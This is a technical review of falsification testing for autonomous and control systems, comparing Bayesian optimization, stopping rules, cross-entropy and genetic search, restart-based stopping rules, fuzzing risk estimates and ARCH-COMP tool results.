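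Awasthi and colleagues applied Bayesian optimization to a motion planner that follows or overtakes a slower car on a two-lane highway. They varied both cars' speeds and the starting gap, and later added the car's sideways position, the wind and the road friction. The planner could fail by leaving the road or by finding no solution. After 15 initial simulations with three parameters, or 30 with six, each search continued until it had found both kinds of failure or reached its limit. With three parameters, this typically took fewer than 100 simulations, compared with 1,331 for a full grid. With six, the full grid had 19,800 points, and Awasthi and colleagues report that the search needed two orders of magnitude fewer simulations.

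The study has no random baseline, but its grid results supply one. Of the 1,331 scenarios, 56 left the road and 52 had no solution. Drawing scenarios at random from that grid would produce both kinds of failure after 37 draws on average. A random search of 150 draws, the limit for each search, would miss one of the two less than 1% of the time. With probability of improvement as the acquisition function, Bayesian optimization missed one in 5 of 10 searches that used a continuous margin and in 2 of 10 that used a yes/no one. With six parameters, random draws would find both kinds after about 28 attempts on average, yet one of the directed searches needed 472. The study shows that Bayesian optimization needs far fewer simulations than a complete grid, but so does random search when about 4% of scenarios fail in each way. (The ARCH-COMP falsification competition, as Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues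 describe it, includes both a Bayesian optimization tool and a uniform random baseline.)

### Three stopping rules

A fixed budget is the most common stopping rule and the easiest to audit. Wang, Wang and Wei (2026), in *Regret-Based (ε,δ)-optimal Stopping Criteria for Bayesian Optimization*, object that it can waste evaluations and gives no guarantee about the result. When a search with a fixed budget finds no failure, one can conclude only that the tested scenarios produced none, though this conclusion doesn't depend on any model.

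Testers can instead stop when the largest expected improvement falls below a threshold, but this threshold applies to one point at a time. Suppose the best margin is again 0.8 metres, the threshold is 0.02, and the model predicts a margin of 1.6 metres with a standard deviation of 0.5 at each of 1,000 widely separated points. The expected improvement at each point is about 0.012, so the search stops. Each point has only a 0.07% chance of failing, but if the points are independent, the chance that at least one fails is about 50%.

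Wilson (2024), in *Stopping Bayesian Optimization with Probabilistic Regret Bounds*, proposed a rule that takes the whole space into account. In falsification terms, the search stops when it has a point $x$ whose margin is probably close to the lowest anywhere:

$$P\!\left(\rho(x)-\min_{x'\in X}\rho(x')\le\varepsilon\right)\ge 1-\delta\quad\text{under the model.}$$

This probability is usually intractable, so Wilson estimates it by sampling. The procedure draws a random function from the fitted Gaussian process, finds its minimum with a gradient method from several starting points, and checks whether $x$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum. The share of draws that pass estimates the probability. Sampling continues in growing batches, starting with 64 draws, until a confidence interval for the share lies entirely above or below the required level. Wilson splits $\delta$ between errors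 in this estimate and uncertainty within the model. The estimate takes computing time but no further driving simulations.

Wilson proves that the search eventually stops and that its answer meets the criterion under the model. The proof assumes that the space is a box, that the covariance changes gradually with distance, and that the search would eventually come arbitrarily close to every point.

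A stop under this rule does not by itself mean that the lowest margin is above zero. With $\varepsilon=0.5$ and an observed margin of 0.8 at $x$, it implies a lowest margin of at least 0.3, with probability $1-\delta$ under the model. With an observed margin of 0.3, the lowest could be −0.2. Testers who want to rule out failures can check that condition directly, by counting the drawn functions that stay positive everywhere and stopping when

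$$P\!\left(\min_{x\in X}\rho(x)>0\right)\ge 1-\delta .$$

Wilson's procedure allows this, since it works for any condition that a computer can check on a drawn function.

In Wilson's own tests, the rule succeeded in 96% to 100% of runs when the model had the correct length scales and other settings. Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with the settings either known or fitted during the search. For random functions of six parameters at the lower of two noise levels, with 50 runs per rule, a budget of 512 and a target success rate of 95%, they found:

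| Rule | Known settings: mean stopping iteration | Success | Fitted settings: mean stopping iteration | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | 512 | 100% | 512 | 100% |
| Acquisition value below a threshold | 330 | 66% | 301 | 64% |
| Wilson's rule | 14 | 96% | 8 | 20% |
| Wang and colleagues' rule | 483 | 100% | 124 | 72% |

Success means the best point found was within 0.1 of the true optimum. The success rate of Wilson's rule dropped from 92% to 18% at the higher noise level. Wang and colleagues' rule stops when an upper bound on the remaining gap falls below $\varepsilon$. It used nearly the whole budget with known settings, but with fitted settings, which are the normal case in falsification, it too missed the target.

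### A verification claim built on the search

Akella, Rosolia and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Safety Critical Autonomous Systems via Bayesian Optimization*, used a search of this kind to make a claim about a real Segway, a self-balancing two-wheeled vehicle. Its tilt had to stay below 0.7 radians (40 degrees). A scenario consisted of two goal positions and the time at which the Segway switched from one to the other. They claim that in every such scenario the real Segway meets the tilt requirement with probability at least 0.95.

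The argument combines three premises:

- The lowest margin in the simulator is 0.225 radians.
- In every scenario, the real and simulated motions differ by at most 0.125 throughout the run, with probability at least 0.95.
- The margin changes by no more than the motion does, which makes it Lipschitz continuous with constant 1.

When the real motion stays that close to the simulated one, the real margin is at least 0.225 − 0.125 = 0.1 radians, so the conclusion follows.

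The first premise is the weakest. The search ran for 300 iterations, and the lowest margin it found stopped falling after about 125. Akella and colleagues assume that this margin is the true minimum, citing a theorem that the algorithm converges in expectation. That theorem describes what happens as the number of simulations grows, so it cannot establish that 300 were enough. The claim would still hold if the true minimum were 0.15, but not if it were 0.10. The 0.95 does not account for the risk of a missed minimum, because it covers only random disturbances to the real Segway.

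The second premise comes from 300 pairs of real and simulated runs. If 95% of the pairs stayed within the limit, the true proportion could still be about 93%. The estimate also pools different scenarios, but the premise must hold in each one. As a final check, the real Segway passed seven runs of the worst scenario found, but a machine that fails 30% of the time would pass seven in a row about 8% of the time.

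*Learning Performance Bounds for Safety-Critical Systems* (Akella, Rosolia and Ames, 2021) replaced the assumption about the minimum with a stopping test. Its search chooses the point $x$ with the smallest lower confidence bound, $\mu(x)-\beta\sigma(x)$, and stops when $2\beta\sigma(x)\le\alpha$. If the model's error is at most $\beta\sigma$ everywhere, no point has a true margin below the bound at $x$, and the true margin at $x$ is at most $\mu(x)+\beta\sigma(x)$. The true margin at $x$ therefore exceeds the lowest margin by no more than $2\beta\sigma(x)$, which is at most $\alpha$ when the search stops.

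With an allowance $c$ for noise in the last observed margin $y$, the lowest expected margin is at least $y-\alpha-c$, with probability at least

$$\left(1-\frac{R}{c\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-c^2/2R^2}\right)(1-\delta),$$

where $R$ limits the size of the noise. If the invented search stopped with $y=0.8$, $\alpha=0.3$ and $c=0.2$, the lowest margin would be at least 0.3 metres.

The value of $\beta$ depends on $B$, an upper limit on how strongly the margin can vary, measured in the norm of the chosen covariance function. For the covariance function given earlier, with $s=1$ and equal length scales, the margin can't change by more than $B/\ell$ per unit of straight-line distance. This limit is therefore another form of the rate limit $L$ in the covering proof, and testers have to supply it. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) makes the related criticism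 that most such algorithms use a fixed $\beta$, which weakens their guarantees in practice.

In the 2021 demonstration, a noisier copy of the simulator stood in for the real Segway. Direct testing used 385 tests of this stand-in and gave a lower limit of 0.31 with probability 0.92. An indirect method, which separately bounds the simulator's lowest margin and its greatest disagreement with the stand-in, used only 128 tests but gave a weaker result, a lower limit of 0 with probability 0.84. Both limits apply to an average margin minus a fraction of its standard deviation, so individual runs can still fail.

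### When the surrogate is wrong

Like the covering proof, these stopping rules need a smoothness assumption. Tavory and Cohen (2026) prove this in *Prequential E-Values for Selected-GP Near-Optimality Certificates* by adding a deep dip to the function between the simulated points. The observations stay the same, so the search stops at the same point without finding the dip.

A Gaussian process with a long length scale all but rules out such dips. In the invented example, suppose two simulations at sun elevations of 0.25 and 0.417, with all other parameters equal, both give a margin of 1.6 metres. If the prior mean is also 1.6 metres and the prior standard deviation is 1 metre, the model predicts 1.6 metres halfway between them, inside a failing band from 0.30 to 0.40. With a length scale of 0.5, the standard deviation there is 0.02 metres, so a failure would be 80 standard deviations below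 the prediction. With a length scale of 0.05, the standard deviation is 0.94 metres and the chance of a failure is about 4%.

Fitting the length scales to the data tends to make them long. Outside the failing region, the invented margin varies only with vehicle speed, so a fit with a separate length scale for each parameter would give sun, rain and contrast very long ones. Functions drawn from that model barely change with those three parameters and almost never fall below zero between the simulated points. The version of Wilson's rule that checks for a positive minimum would then stop the search early, with a high estimated probability that no failure exists.

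Wilson reports a milder case of the same error. On a standard six-parameter test function, a third of the runs overestimated the function's smoothness and settled at a local minimum of −3.20, whereas the true minimum is −3.32. The rule succeeded in 64% of runs.

Jumps in the margin cause more trouble, because functions drawn from a Gaussian process with this covariance are smooth. When a camera loses a pedestrian and the margin drops abruptly, no single length scale describes both the drop and the gentle slope before it, and $B$ has no finite value, just as $L$ had none. In one of Ramezani and colleagues' benchmarks, the requirement concerned a sequence of gears, so the margin had only two values, one for passing and one for failing. Plain Bayesian optimization never falsified this requirement. The versions of TuRBO succeeded in 25% to 45% of searches, and the baseline of corners and random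 points succeeded in 30%.

Short length scales make the model more conservative, but they are impractical when there are many parameters. With a length scale of 0.05 for all five parameters, the space contains $20^5=3.2$ million boxes one length scale wide, and a simulation reveals little about boxes more than a few length scales away. Tavory and Cohen conclude that with tens or hundreds of evaluations, a valid rule will often be unable to issue a certificate once more than a few parameters matter.

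### Checks, local models and restarts

Wilson recommends either cautious priors, which favour short length scales and large variances, or averaging over many possible model settings instead of using only the best fit. He also advises a large fixed budget as a second stopping rule, in case a poor model keeps the search from ever finishing. *Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (2025) likewise caps every run in its comparison of stopping rules.

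Tavory and Cohen test the model's predictions during the search. In falsification terms, the testers write down several complete models before the search, with different length scales. Before each simulation, every model states a limit that the next margin should fall below with probability at most $q$. Each model starts with a score of 1, which changes after each simulation by the factor

$$1+\eta\,(V-q),$$

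where $V$ is 1 if the margin fell below the limit and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is a constant fixed in advance. With $q=0.05$ and $\eta=2$, a violation multiplies the score by 2.9 and a correct prediction multiplies it by 0.9. A model that reaches 20 drops out, so three violations at the start are enough. If a model's limits are valid, the chance that it ever drops out is at most 5%. The stopping decision uses the most pessimistic of the surviving models.

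In a stress test with three parameters and 512 random seeds, this procedure issued a correct certificate in 28.0% of runs and a false one in 9.1%. Fitting a model and then certifying from the same data produced correct certificates in 26.7% of runs and false ones in 18.3%. The procedure therefore halved the rate of false certificates, but about a quarter of all the certificates it issued were still false. Its guarantee holds only if at least one of the declared models is correct.

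Such a check can only catch errors at simulated points. If none of these points falls in the hypothetical failing region, a model with long length scales will pass. It also helps to test the model on 300 held-out uniform random simulations, because they are chosen independently of the search, but there is only a 26% chance that any of them lands in the region.

Local models such as TuRBO's reduce the harm from assuming one length scale for the whole space, and they stop the search from spending its budget at the edges. In exchange, they reveal little about the space outside the box. (Part-X also fits local Gaussian processes, but uses them to estimate the failing share.)

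A local search therefore needs restarts. *Certificate-Guided Pruning for Stochastic Lipschitz Optimization* (2026) restarts a local region only when its best possible value is worse than a value already secured elsewhere. This rule never discards the region that contains the optimum, as long as the bounds hold. For falsification, a region is safe to abandon only if its lowest possible margin is above zero, and proving that also requires a valid limit on how fast the margin can change.

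Restarts from independent random points do not need such a limit. If one run has a 30% chance of finding a particular failure, five independent runs have an 83% chance. If the margin does not help locate a failure, each restart adds little more than the chance that one of its simulations lands in the failing region.

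## Cross-entropy and genetic search, and stopping by counting repeated finds

Cross-entropy search and genetic search are older kinds of directed search that work without a surrogate model. Cross-entropy search keeps a probability distribution over the parameter space and shifts it towards low margins. Genetic search keeps a set of scenarios and generates new ones from the best of them. Both mainly use the ranking of the results, so jumps in the margin affect them less than they affect a Gaussian process. But both can get stuck in one part of the space, and counting simulations without a failure won't reveal this.

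### Cross-entropy search

Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos (2012), in *Falsification of temporal properties of hybrid systems using the cross-entropy method*, applied the method to systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switching. They started from the observation that uniform random inputs are often a poor choice and that a good distribution is hard to pick by hand. The cross-entropy method adapts the distribution during the search:

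1. Draw a batch of points from the current distribution, which can be uniform at first.
2. Simulate them and compute their margins.
3. Keep a fixed fraction with the lowest margins.
4. Refit the distribution to the points kept, and return to step 1.

The refit chooses the distribution parameters $\theta$ that make the kept points $E$ most probable:

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\arg\max_\theta\sum_{x\in E}\log p_\theta(x).$$

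A fitted normal distribution has the mean and standard deviation of the kept points. If the space is divided into cells, each cell's probability is the share of kept points that fell in it. This fit minimises the cross-entropy between the kept points and the fitted distribution, which gives the method its name.

One round in the invented example shows both the strength of the method and its main danger. As before, the margin outside the failing region depends only on vehicle speed, here falling from 3.8 metres at the lowest speed to 0.8 at the highest. The testers draw ten points and keep the three with the lowest margins, which are the last three columns. (The table leaves out the other three parameters.)

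| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle speed | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Sun elevation | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Margin (m) | 3.35 | 2.90 | 2.60 | 2.30 | 2.15 | 2.00 | 1.70 | 1.40 | 1.25 | 1.10 |

The refit gives vehicle speed a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.04, so the next batch will concentrate on high speeds, as intended. It also gives sun elevation a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.06, but only because the three kept points happened to have similar values. If the failures lie at sun elevations between 0.30 and 0.40, fewer than one draw in 100,000 will now fall in that range, compared with one in ten before the refit.

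Larger batches slow this down but don't stop it. If the testers keep ten points per round, the variance of a parameter that has no effect on the margin shrinks by a tenth per round on average. After 20 rounds, about 12% of the variance is left.

A common remedy is to move only part of the way to the refitted distribution. In the example, averaging the old and new means and standard deviations would restore the chance of hitting the sun band to about 9%, but the distribution would keep shrinking in later rounds. Reserving a tenth of every batch for uniform random points protects the search more reliably. In a search of 3,000 simulations, the 300 reserved ones would have a 26% chance of finding the fault, however badly the fitted distribution had collapsed.

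The choice of distribution also determines which failures the method can focus its sampling on. Sankaranarayanan and Fainekos considered several, from a complete division of the space into cells to a factored distribution, which stores only selected dependencies between parameters. With ten bins for each of five parameters, a complete division has 100,000 cells, far too many to estimate from a few hundred simulations. Treating the parameters as independent takes only 50 probabilities, but such a distribution can't represent a failure that occurs only with low sun and heavy rain or with high sun and light rain, so it would spread its draws over all four combinations.

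*BEACON* (Yancosek and Baheri, 2024) combines a similar refit with Bayesian optimization, which chooses 20 simulations within a zone. The five with the lowest margins determine the next zone, which extends one standard deviation either side of their mean in each parameter. In five dimensions this narrows the search very quickly. Even if those five points were spread evenly over the whole space, the next zone would typically cover only about 6% of it.

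### Genetic search

Genetic search represents each scenario as a list of parameter values and works on a population of scenarios. Selection picks parents, favouring those with better results. Crossover combines two parents into a child, which might get a low sun from one and a fast car from the other. Mutation then changes a value or two at random. The process repeats with the new generation.

*Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms* (Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues, 2018) applied this approach to an industrial emergency braking system with a camera. Four parameters described the road shape, rain or snow, fog, and visibility. Five more set the car's speed and the pedestrian's speed, position and direction. A scenario counted as critical if the pedestrian was within 50 centimetres of the camera's field of view, the system was more than 50% certain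 it had detected a pedestrian, and the car hit the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h.

The search therefore tried to minimise distance and maximise both certainty and impact speed. It used NSGA-II, a standard genetic algorithm for several objectives, which compares scenarios by dominance. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If the distances are equal, a collision at 40 km/h with a certainty of 0.7 dominates one at 35 km/h with 0.6, but not one at 35 km/h with 0.9. The algorithm favours scenarios that no other dominates, so nobody has to choose weights for the objectives.

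The population held 100 scenarios. The first generation covered as many pairs of road and weather values as possible. To select a parent, the algorithm drew two scenarios at random and took the better one. Crossover mixed only the speeds, positions and directions, so new combinations of weather could arise only through mutation. Mutation changed each eligible parameter with a probability of 0.11 and never changed the road shape.

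Ben Abdessalem and colleagues compared plain NSGA-II with a version guided by decision trees, classifiers that split the scenarios on one parameter at a time. After every five generations, the guided version built a tree from all the scenarios simulated so far and continued the search only in the branches where most scenarios were critical. An early tree had 1,200 scenarios, 21% of them critical. One of its branches (a curved road and a pedestrian moving at 7.2 km/h or more within a certain range of directions) had 230 scenarios, 69% of them critical. During a search, the average size of the regions covered by these mostly critical branches fell from 17.2% of the space to 3.5%.

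In 15 runs of 24 hours each, plain NSGA-II found 411 distinct critical scenarios and the guided version found 731, or about 27 and 49 per run. This is a clear gain for engineers who want many examples of a known weakness. It is weaker evidence that guidance helps find a first failure, because failures were common in these runs and the trees can't guide the search until some scenarios have failed.

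The definition of a critical scenario matters more for a perception test. A scenario counts as critical only if the system detected the pedestrian, and the search favors high certainty. A collision in which the camera never detects her, as in the invented example, would not count, and the certainty objective would steer the search away from it. Such a search could report no critical scenarios for a camera that misses every pedestrian.

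Faulty labels can hide failures too. In early results, curved roads didn't appear among the critical regions, although engineers would expect late detections there. An error in the sensor's time-to-collision output had caused some collisions to be labelled non-critical. Replaying a sample of passes and checking them by eye would be an easy safeguard against such errors.

The study also shows why a budget should be set in simulations rather than hours. At the reported average of 1.2 minutes per simulation, 24 hours allows 1,200 simulations, or 12 generations of 100. Plain NSGA-II completed 22 generations on average, so either many simulations were faster than average or not every child needed a new simulation. The 24-hour limit doesn't show which explanation is right, and a faster computer would run more simulations in the same time.

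### Diffusion models and language models as search engines

Newer methods change how the next scenario is proposed, and their weaknesses are easiest to see in the same terms. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, train a diffusion model on pairs of inputs and the resulting system behaviour. The trained model generates plausible pairs at little cost. A separate score $S$, learned from real simulations, estimates how close each pair is to failure, and the search samples from the tilted distribution

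$$p_\beta(z)\propto p(z)\,e^{\beta S(z)},$$

where $z$ is a pair, $p$ is the diffusion model's distribution and $\beta$ sets the strength of the tilt. Only the selected candidate goes to the simulator. Every reported counterexample is therefore a real one within the simulation, even if the diffusion model predicted the behaviour wrongly.

If a fraction $p_F$ of the original samples fail, the fraction after tilting is

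$$\frac{p_F M_F}{p_F M_F+(1-p_F)M_P},$$

where $M_F$ and $M_P$ are the average values of $e^{\beta S}$ among failures and passes. Suppose $p_F$ is 0.001 and every failure scores one point higher than every pass. With $\beta=7$, at least 52% of the samples will be failures.

Khandait and colleagues state that failures have to tend to score higher than passes for tilting to work. In the invented example, a score learned from passing runs would rise with vehicle speed, which has nothing to do with the fault. Failures and passes would then have the same distribution of scores, so $M_F$ would equal $M_P$ and the failing fraction would stay at 0.001 however strong the tilt. If the score rated failures as safer than passes, tilting would make failures rarer. Khandait and colleagues also warn that a stronger tilt can magnify the diffusion model's errors. Tilting can only reweight what the model generates,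 so a larger $\beta$ won't produce scenarios with low sun if the training data contained none.

The language-model search of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues has no explicit distribution. Besides the earlier inputs and margins, its prompt includes the resulting output signals and their values at the critical moment, when the margin was smallest. The search relies heavily on the names of the inputs and outputs. For example, "throttle" and "speed" are enough to suggest full throttle when the requirement is a speed limit.

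A language model might predict that low sun and heavy rain are dangerous for a camera, but the parameter names give no indication that the dangerous range of scaled sun elevation runs from 0.30 to 0.40. A tester also can't state the probability that the model will propose a point in a given region, so a long series of passes on points it proposes has no obvious statistical meaning. Anyone who relies on such a series should at least keep the prompts and the model version, because nobody can repeat the search without them.

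### Signs of collapse in the log

A genetic population can become uniform about as quickly as a cross-entropy distribution narrows. For example, a population of 100 with a single objective might contain one scenario that is better than all the others. If selection always takes the better of two random candidates, without crossover or mutation, copies of that scenario make up about 47% of the population after six generations and 92% after eight. Crossover between near-identical parents produces near-identical children, so by then only mutation can introduce anything new. Having several objectives slows this loss of variety because selection keeps scenarios that trade off the objectives differently, but those scenarios may all have the same weather.

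The testers can watch for this if they log a few quantities in every round:

| Quantity | Pattern that suggests a collapse |
|---|---|
| Spread of each parameter | Falls towards zero while all margins are positive |
| Distinct scenarios in the population | Falls, with many near-duplicates among the children |
| Distance from each new scenario to the nearest earlier one | Shrinks to almost nothing |
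| Lowest and average margin | Meet at a positive value |
| Three-way combinations of bins covered | Stops growing although most are still empty |

Testers should log the spread of each parameter separately. In the worked round, the narrow range of vehicle speeds was a result of the search, while the range of sun elevations was narrow by chance. An average over all parameters would not distinguish the two. To check whether a range is narrow by chance, testers can vary that parameter over its whole range in the best scenario and see whether the margin changes.

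### Why "no improvement" is a poor reason to stop

Many searches end when the lowest margin has not improved for some number of generations. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues mention a version of this rule as an alternative to a time limit. The rule is a sensible way to save computing time, but it provides very little information about the system.

An undirected search draws 100 independent random points per generation. After 100 generations, the next ten will bring no improvement with probability 100/110, or 91%, because the lowest of the 11,000 margins is equally likely to be anywhere in the sequence and so usually falls in the first 10,000. This holds for any system, safe or unsafe, as long as ties between margins are negligible.

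With a directed search, the rule can be worse than uninformative. Suppose again that ten generations of 100 simulations pass without improvement. Uniform random simulations would have had a 63% chance of finding the invented fault, but simulations drawn from a distribution that had collapsed onto high speeds and a sun elevation of 0.67 would have had almost no chance. The stopping rule is met in both cases, and the collapsed search will meet it sooner.

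Corso and colleagues write that when a black-box test finds no failures, more sampling will increase confidence in the system's safety. But if the search has collapsed onto a small region of the parameter space, a thousand more simulations hardly increase that confidence.

Yancosek and Baheri make better use of stagnation. In their experiments, the search moved to an unexplored part of the space after two zones in a row without improvement, and it continued until the simulation budget ran out.

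### Counting distinct low points

Restarts can also provide a statistical basis for deciding when to stop. The testers run a local search downhill from a random starting point until the margin stops falling, record where it ended, and repeat from new random points chosen independently of earlier results. If 50 restarts keep ending at the same six low points, there are probably few others that a local search would reach from a large part of the space, but if they end at 40 different points, there are probably many more.

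Boender and Rinnooy Kan, in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, turned this intuition into formulas. Each low point has a region of attraction, the set of starting points from which the local search ends there. With uniform random starts, the chance of reaching a particular low point equals the volume of its region. The analysis begins with a prior in which every number of low points is equally likely, as is every way of dividing the space among them. After $n$ restarts that ended at $w$ distinct low points, the expected total number is

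$$\frac{w(n-1)}{n-w-2},$$

and the expected share of the space that leads to unseen low points is

$$\frac{w(w+1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

That share is also the probability that the next restart will find a new one. The probability that all of them have already turned up is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{w}\frac{n-1-i}{n-1+i}.$$

For six low points, assuming that no new one appears in the meantime, the formulas give:

| Restarts | Expected number of low points | Share leading to unseen ones | Probability that none is unseen |
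|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.0 | 1.7% | 42% |
| 66 | 6.7 | 1.0% | 52% |
| 93 | 6.5 | 0.5% | 63% |

With 40 distinct low points after 50 restarts, the expected total would be 245, and two-thirds of the space would lead to unseen ones.

Boender and Rinnooy Kan derive several stopping rules from these quantities. One stops when the expected number of low points, rounded to a whole number, equals the number found, which takes 93 restarts in this case. Even then there is a 37% chance that at least one low point is missing. Another stops when the share leading to known low points exceeds a chosen level, and a level of 99% would take 66 restarts. A third assigns a loss to each missed low point, measured in restarts. If missing one is as bad as having to run 100 restarts, the search should go on while the next restart has more than a 1% chance of finding a new one, which again means 66 restarts. An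 advantage of this rule is that someone has to state the loss, which would have to be far higher for a safety requirement.

They tried four rules based on such penalties on seven standard test functions with two to ten minima. They had to roughly double the number of restarts to find each new minimum. On the function with ten minima, only the rule that applied a fixed penalty for missing any minimum at all ran long enough to find the last one, and it then went on for twice as long as necessary. Among later alternatives, one of the rules in *Stopping Rules for Box-Constrained Stochastic Global Optimization* (2007) measures how much of the search domain the restarts have covered.

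Testers who use the rule on a driving system need to decide carefully which low points count as distinct. If sun, rain and contrast have no effect on the margin in most of the space, every search will end at the highest vehicle speed but with different values of those three parameters. Counting each endpoint separately would then give 50 low points from 50 restarts, a case for which the formulas are not defined, while grouping them by the parameters that affect the margin would give one. Because the grouping rule changes the result, the testers should write it down before they start.

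Boender and Rinnooy Kan note that the starting points can be drawn from any fixed distribution, not just a uniform one, and that each region of attraction is then measured by its probability under that distribution. Drawing starts from the exposure distribution would measure each region as a share of real driving conditions instead of a share of the parameter box. The rule does not allow choosing the next start based on earlier results, as a search does when it moves to an unexplored area.

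### The same problem in software fuzzing

Software testers face a similar question in fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of generated inputs to make it crash. When a long campaign has found no crash, they want to know the residual risk, the chance that the next input would reveal one. A standard tool is the Good–Turing estimate. If $f_1$ kinds of behaviour have occurred exactly once in $n$ independent inputs, the estimated probability that the next input shows a new kind is

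$$\frac{f_1}{n}.$$

The reasoning is that if any one of the $n$ results had come last, it would have been new only if its kind occurred once.

Restarts can use the same estimate. Suppose that 50 restarts reached six low points 20, 12, 8, 5, 3 and 2 times. None was found only once, so the estimate is zero. If the counts were 45, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 1, it would be 5/50, or 10%. Boender and Rinnooy Kan's formula gives 1.7% in both cases because, under their prior, it depends only on $n$ and $w$. When many low points were found only once, there is good reason to distrust the 1.7%. An estimate of zero should not be trusted either, because it does not show that every low point has been found. Both numbers can be calculated from the same restarts, so it is easy to report both.

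Most modern fuzzers, however, are directed searches. They keep the inputs that reached new code and mutate them further, so the chance of finding a given error changes during the campaign. In *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) call the resulting estimation error adaptive bias. They found that estimators designed for undirected fuzzing substantially underestimate the remaining risk in a directed campaign, so an engineer who relies on them may stop far too early.

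The same bias would appear if testers applied Good–Turing to the individual simulations of a cross-entropy search. After the search collapses, every simulation resembles earlier ones, nothing occurs only once, and the estimate drops to zero. Testers can avoid this by counting each restart as a single observation. The local search within a restart can adapt in any way, provided that it starts at an independent random point and uses no results from earlier restarts.

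### A failing region inside the wrong territory

Restart counting works well when a failure has a wide slope around it. If a tenth of the space leads downhill to the failure, 50 restarts will almost certainly find it. But a failing region can also be small and surrounded by points that lead downhill to a harmless low point. Searches that start just outside the region then end at the known low point, with nothing unusual in their log.

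The invented fault is of this kind. From nearly every starting point, the local search raises the vehicle speed and leaves the weather alone, so it finds the fault only if it starts within the three failing bands. Fifty restarts therefore miss the fault with probability $0.999^{50}$, or 95%. If they miss it, they all end at the highest speed, which the testers would count as one low point. With $w=1$, the formulas then give a 96% probability that no other low point exists. That conclusion is wrong, even though the estimated share of starts leading to unseen low points, 0.08%, is close to the true 0.1%.

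This is partly due to the prior. If there are seven low points, the prior gives any particular one only a 0.6% chance of having a region of attraction that covers 0.001 of the space or less. A tester who expects narrow perception faults doesn't believe that prior and shouldn't use a probability derived from it.

Restarts also use many simulations. If each local search takes 30 simulations, 50 restarts take 1,500. The same number of uniform random simulations would find the invented fault 78% of the time, compared with 5% for the restarts. For a failure that fills only a ten-thousandth of the space but that local searches reach from a tenth of it, the random simulations would succeed 14% of the time and the restarts more than 99%. Since nobody knows beforehand which kind of failure a camera has, it makes sense to split the budget between random simulations and restarts.

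## Measuring how often a search misses failures that exist

For random sampling, testers can calculate the detection rate from the share of scenarios that fail. For a directed search, the rate also depends on how the search responds to the margins it encounters, which nobody can calculate in advance for a real system. Testers can instead measure the rate by running the search repeatedly on a system they know can fail and counting the runs that find a counterexample.

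### Eight tools on the same control systems

ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for tools that test and verify control systems, produces such counts. Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report*, compared eight falsification tools on models that include an automatic transmission, a line of five cars and a pacemaker. The rules called for ten runs per requirement, with a cut-off of 1,500 simulations per run. The published tables also give results for uniform random search. These are the numbers of runs, out of ten, that found a counterexample when the format of the inputs was fixed:

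| Requirement | Random | ARIsTEO | ATheNA | ConBO-LS | ForeSee | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AT1 (speed limit) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| CC4 (gap between cars) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 8 | 8 | no result |
| CC5 (gaps between cars) | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| PM (pacemaker) | 6 | 7 | 10 | 10 | 0 | no result | 10 |

ARIsTEO searches a model of the system that takes little compute to run, then checks what it finds on the original system. ATheNA combines the margin with hints written by an engineer. ConBO-LS is a form of Bayesian optimization, ForeSee combines a tree search with local descent, CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, and GLLMPro uses a language model to generate inputs.

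AT1 is the speed limit from the earlier example of Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues. Random search, ARIsTEO and ATheNA found no violation of it in any of their ten runs. CRLFal and GLLMPro found one in every run, CRLFal after 31 simulations on average and GLLMPro with its first simulation.

This failure is hard to hit by chance because even full throttle throughout barely exceeds the limit. In the competition's fixed format, the inputs can change every five seconds, which leaves four throttle values and four brake values before the deadline. If each had to lie in the best tenth of its range, a random draw would succeed once in 100 million attempts. A language model can use the signal names to choose high throttle and low brake directly. But ATheNA's hints also favoured those inputs, and it still did not find the failure.

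The tools differed even more on AFC33, which requires an engine's air-fuel ratio to stay within 0.7% of its target. Random search, ARIsTEO, ATheNA and ConBO-LS never found a counterexample. FlexiFal, which uses decision trees, found one in every run, and another tool found one on its first simulation in all ten runs. If the random runs used their full budgets, 15,000 random simulations passed, so the failing share of the search space is probably below 0.02%. Because that region is so small, the tool that succeeded on its first simulation every time presumably starts from a point that happens to fail.

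In 2026 no tool falsified SC, a requirement on the pressure in a steam condenser controlled by a neural network. A year earlier, a tool called FReaK had falsified it in all ten runs, after 45 simulations on average, as Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) report in *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*. FReaK did not enter in 2026, so a reader with only that year's tables might wrongly conclude that the condenser meets its requirement. FReaK succeeded under the rules that let each team choose its input format, so some of the other tools may have searched spaces that contained no counterexample. In the fixed format no tool falsified SC in either year, and the tables don't show whether a counterexample exists there.

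The tools that did best on AT1 have blind spots of their own. GLLMPro missed CC5 in three of its ten runs, although random search always found a counterexample there, after 37 simulations on average. ForeSee never falsified the pacemaker, whereas random search did so in six runs. (It would be a mistake to pick a tool for a camera-based system because it did well on AT1. That failure sits in a corner of the space, and the fault in the invented example can lie anywhere.)

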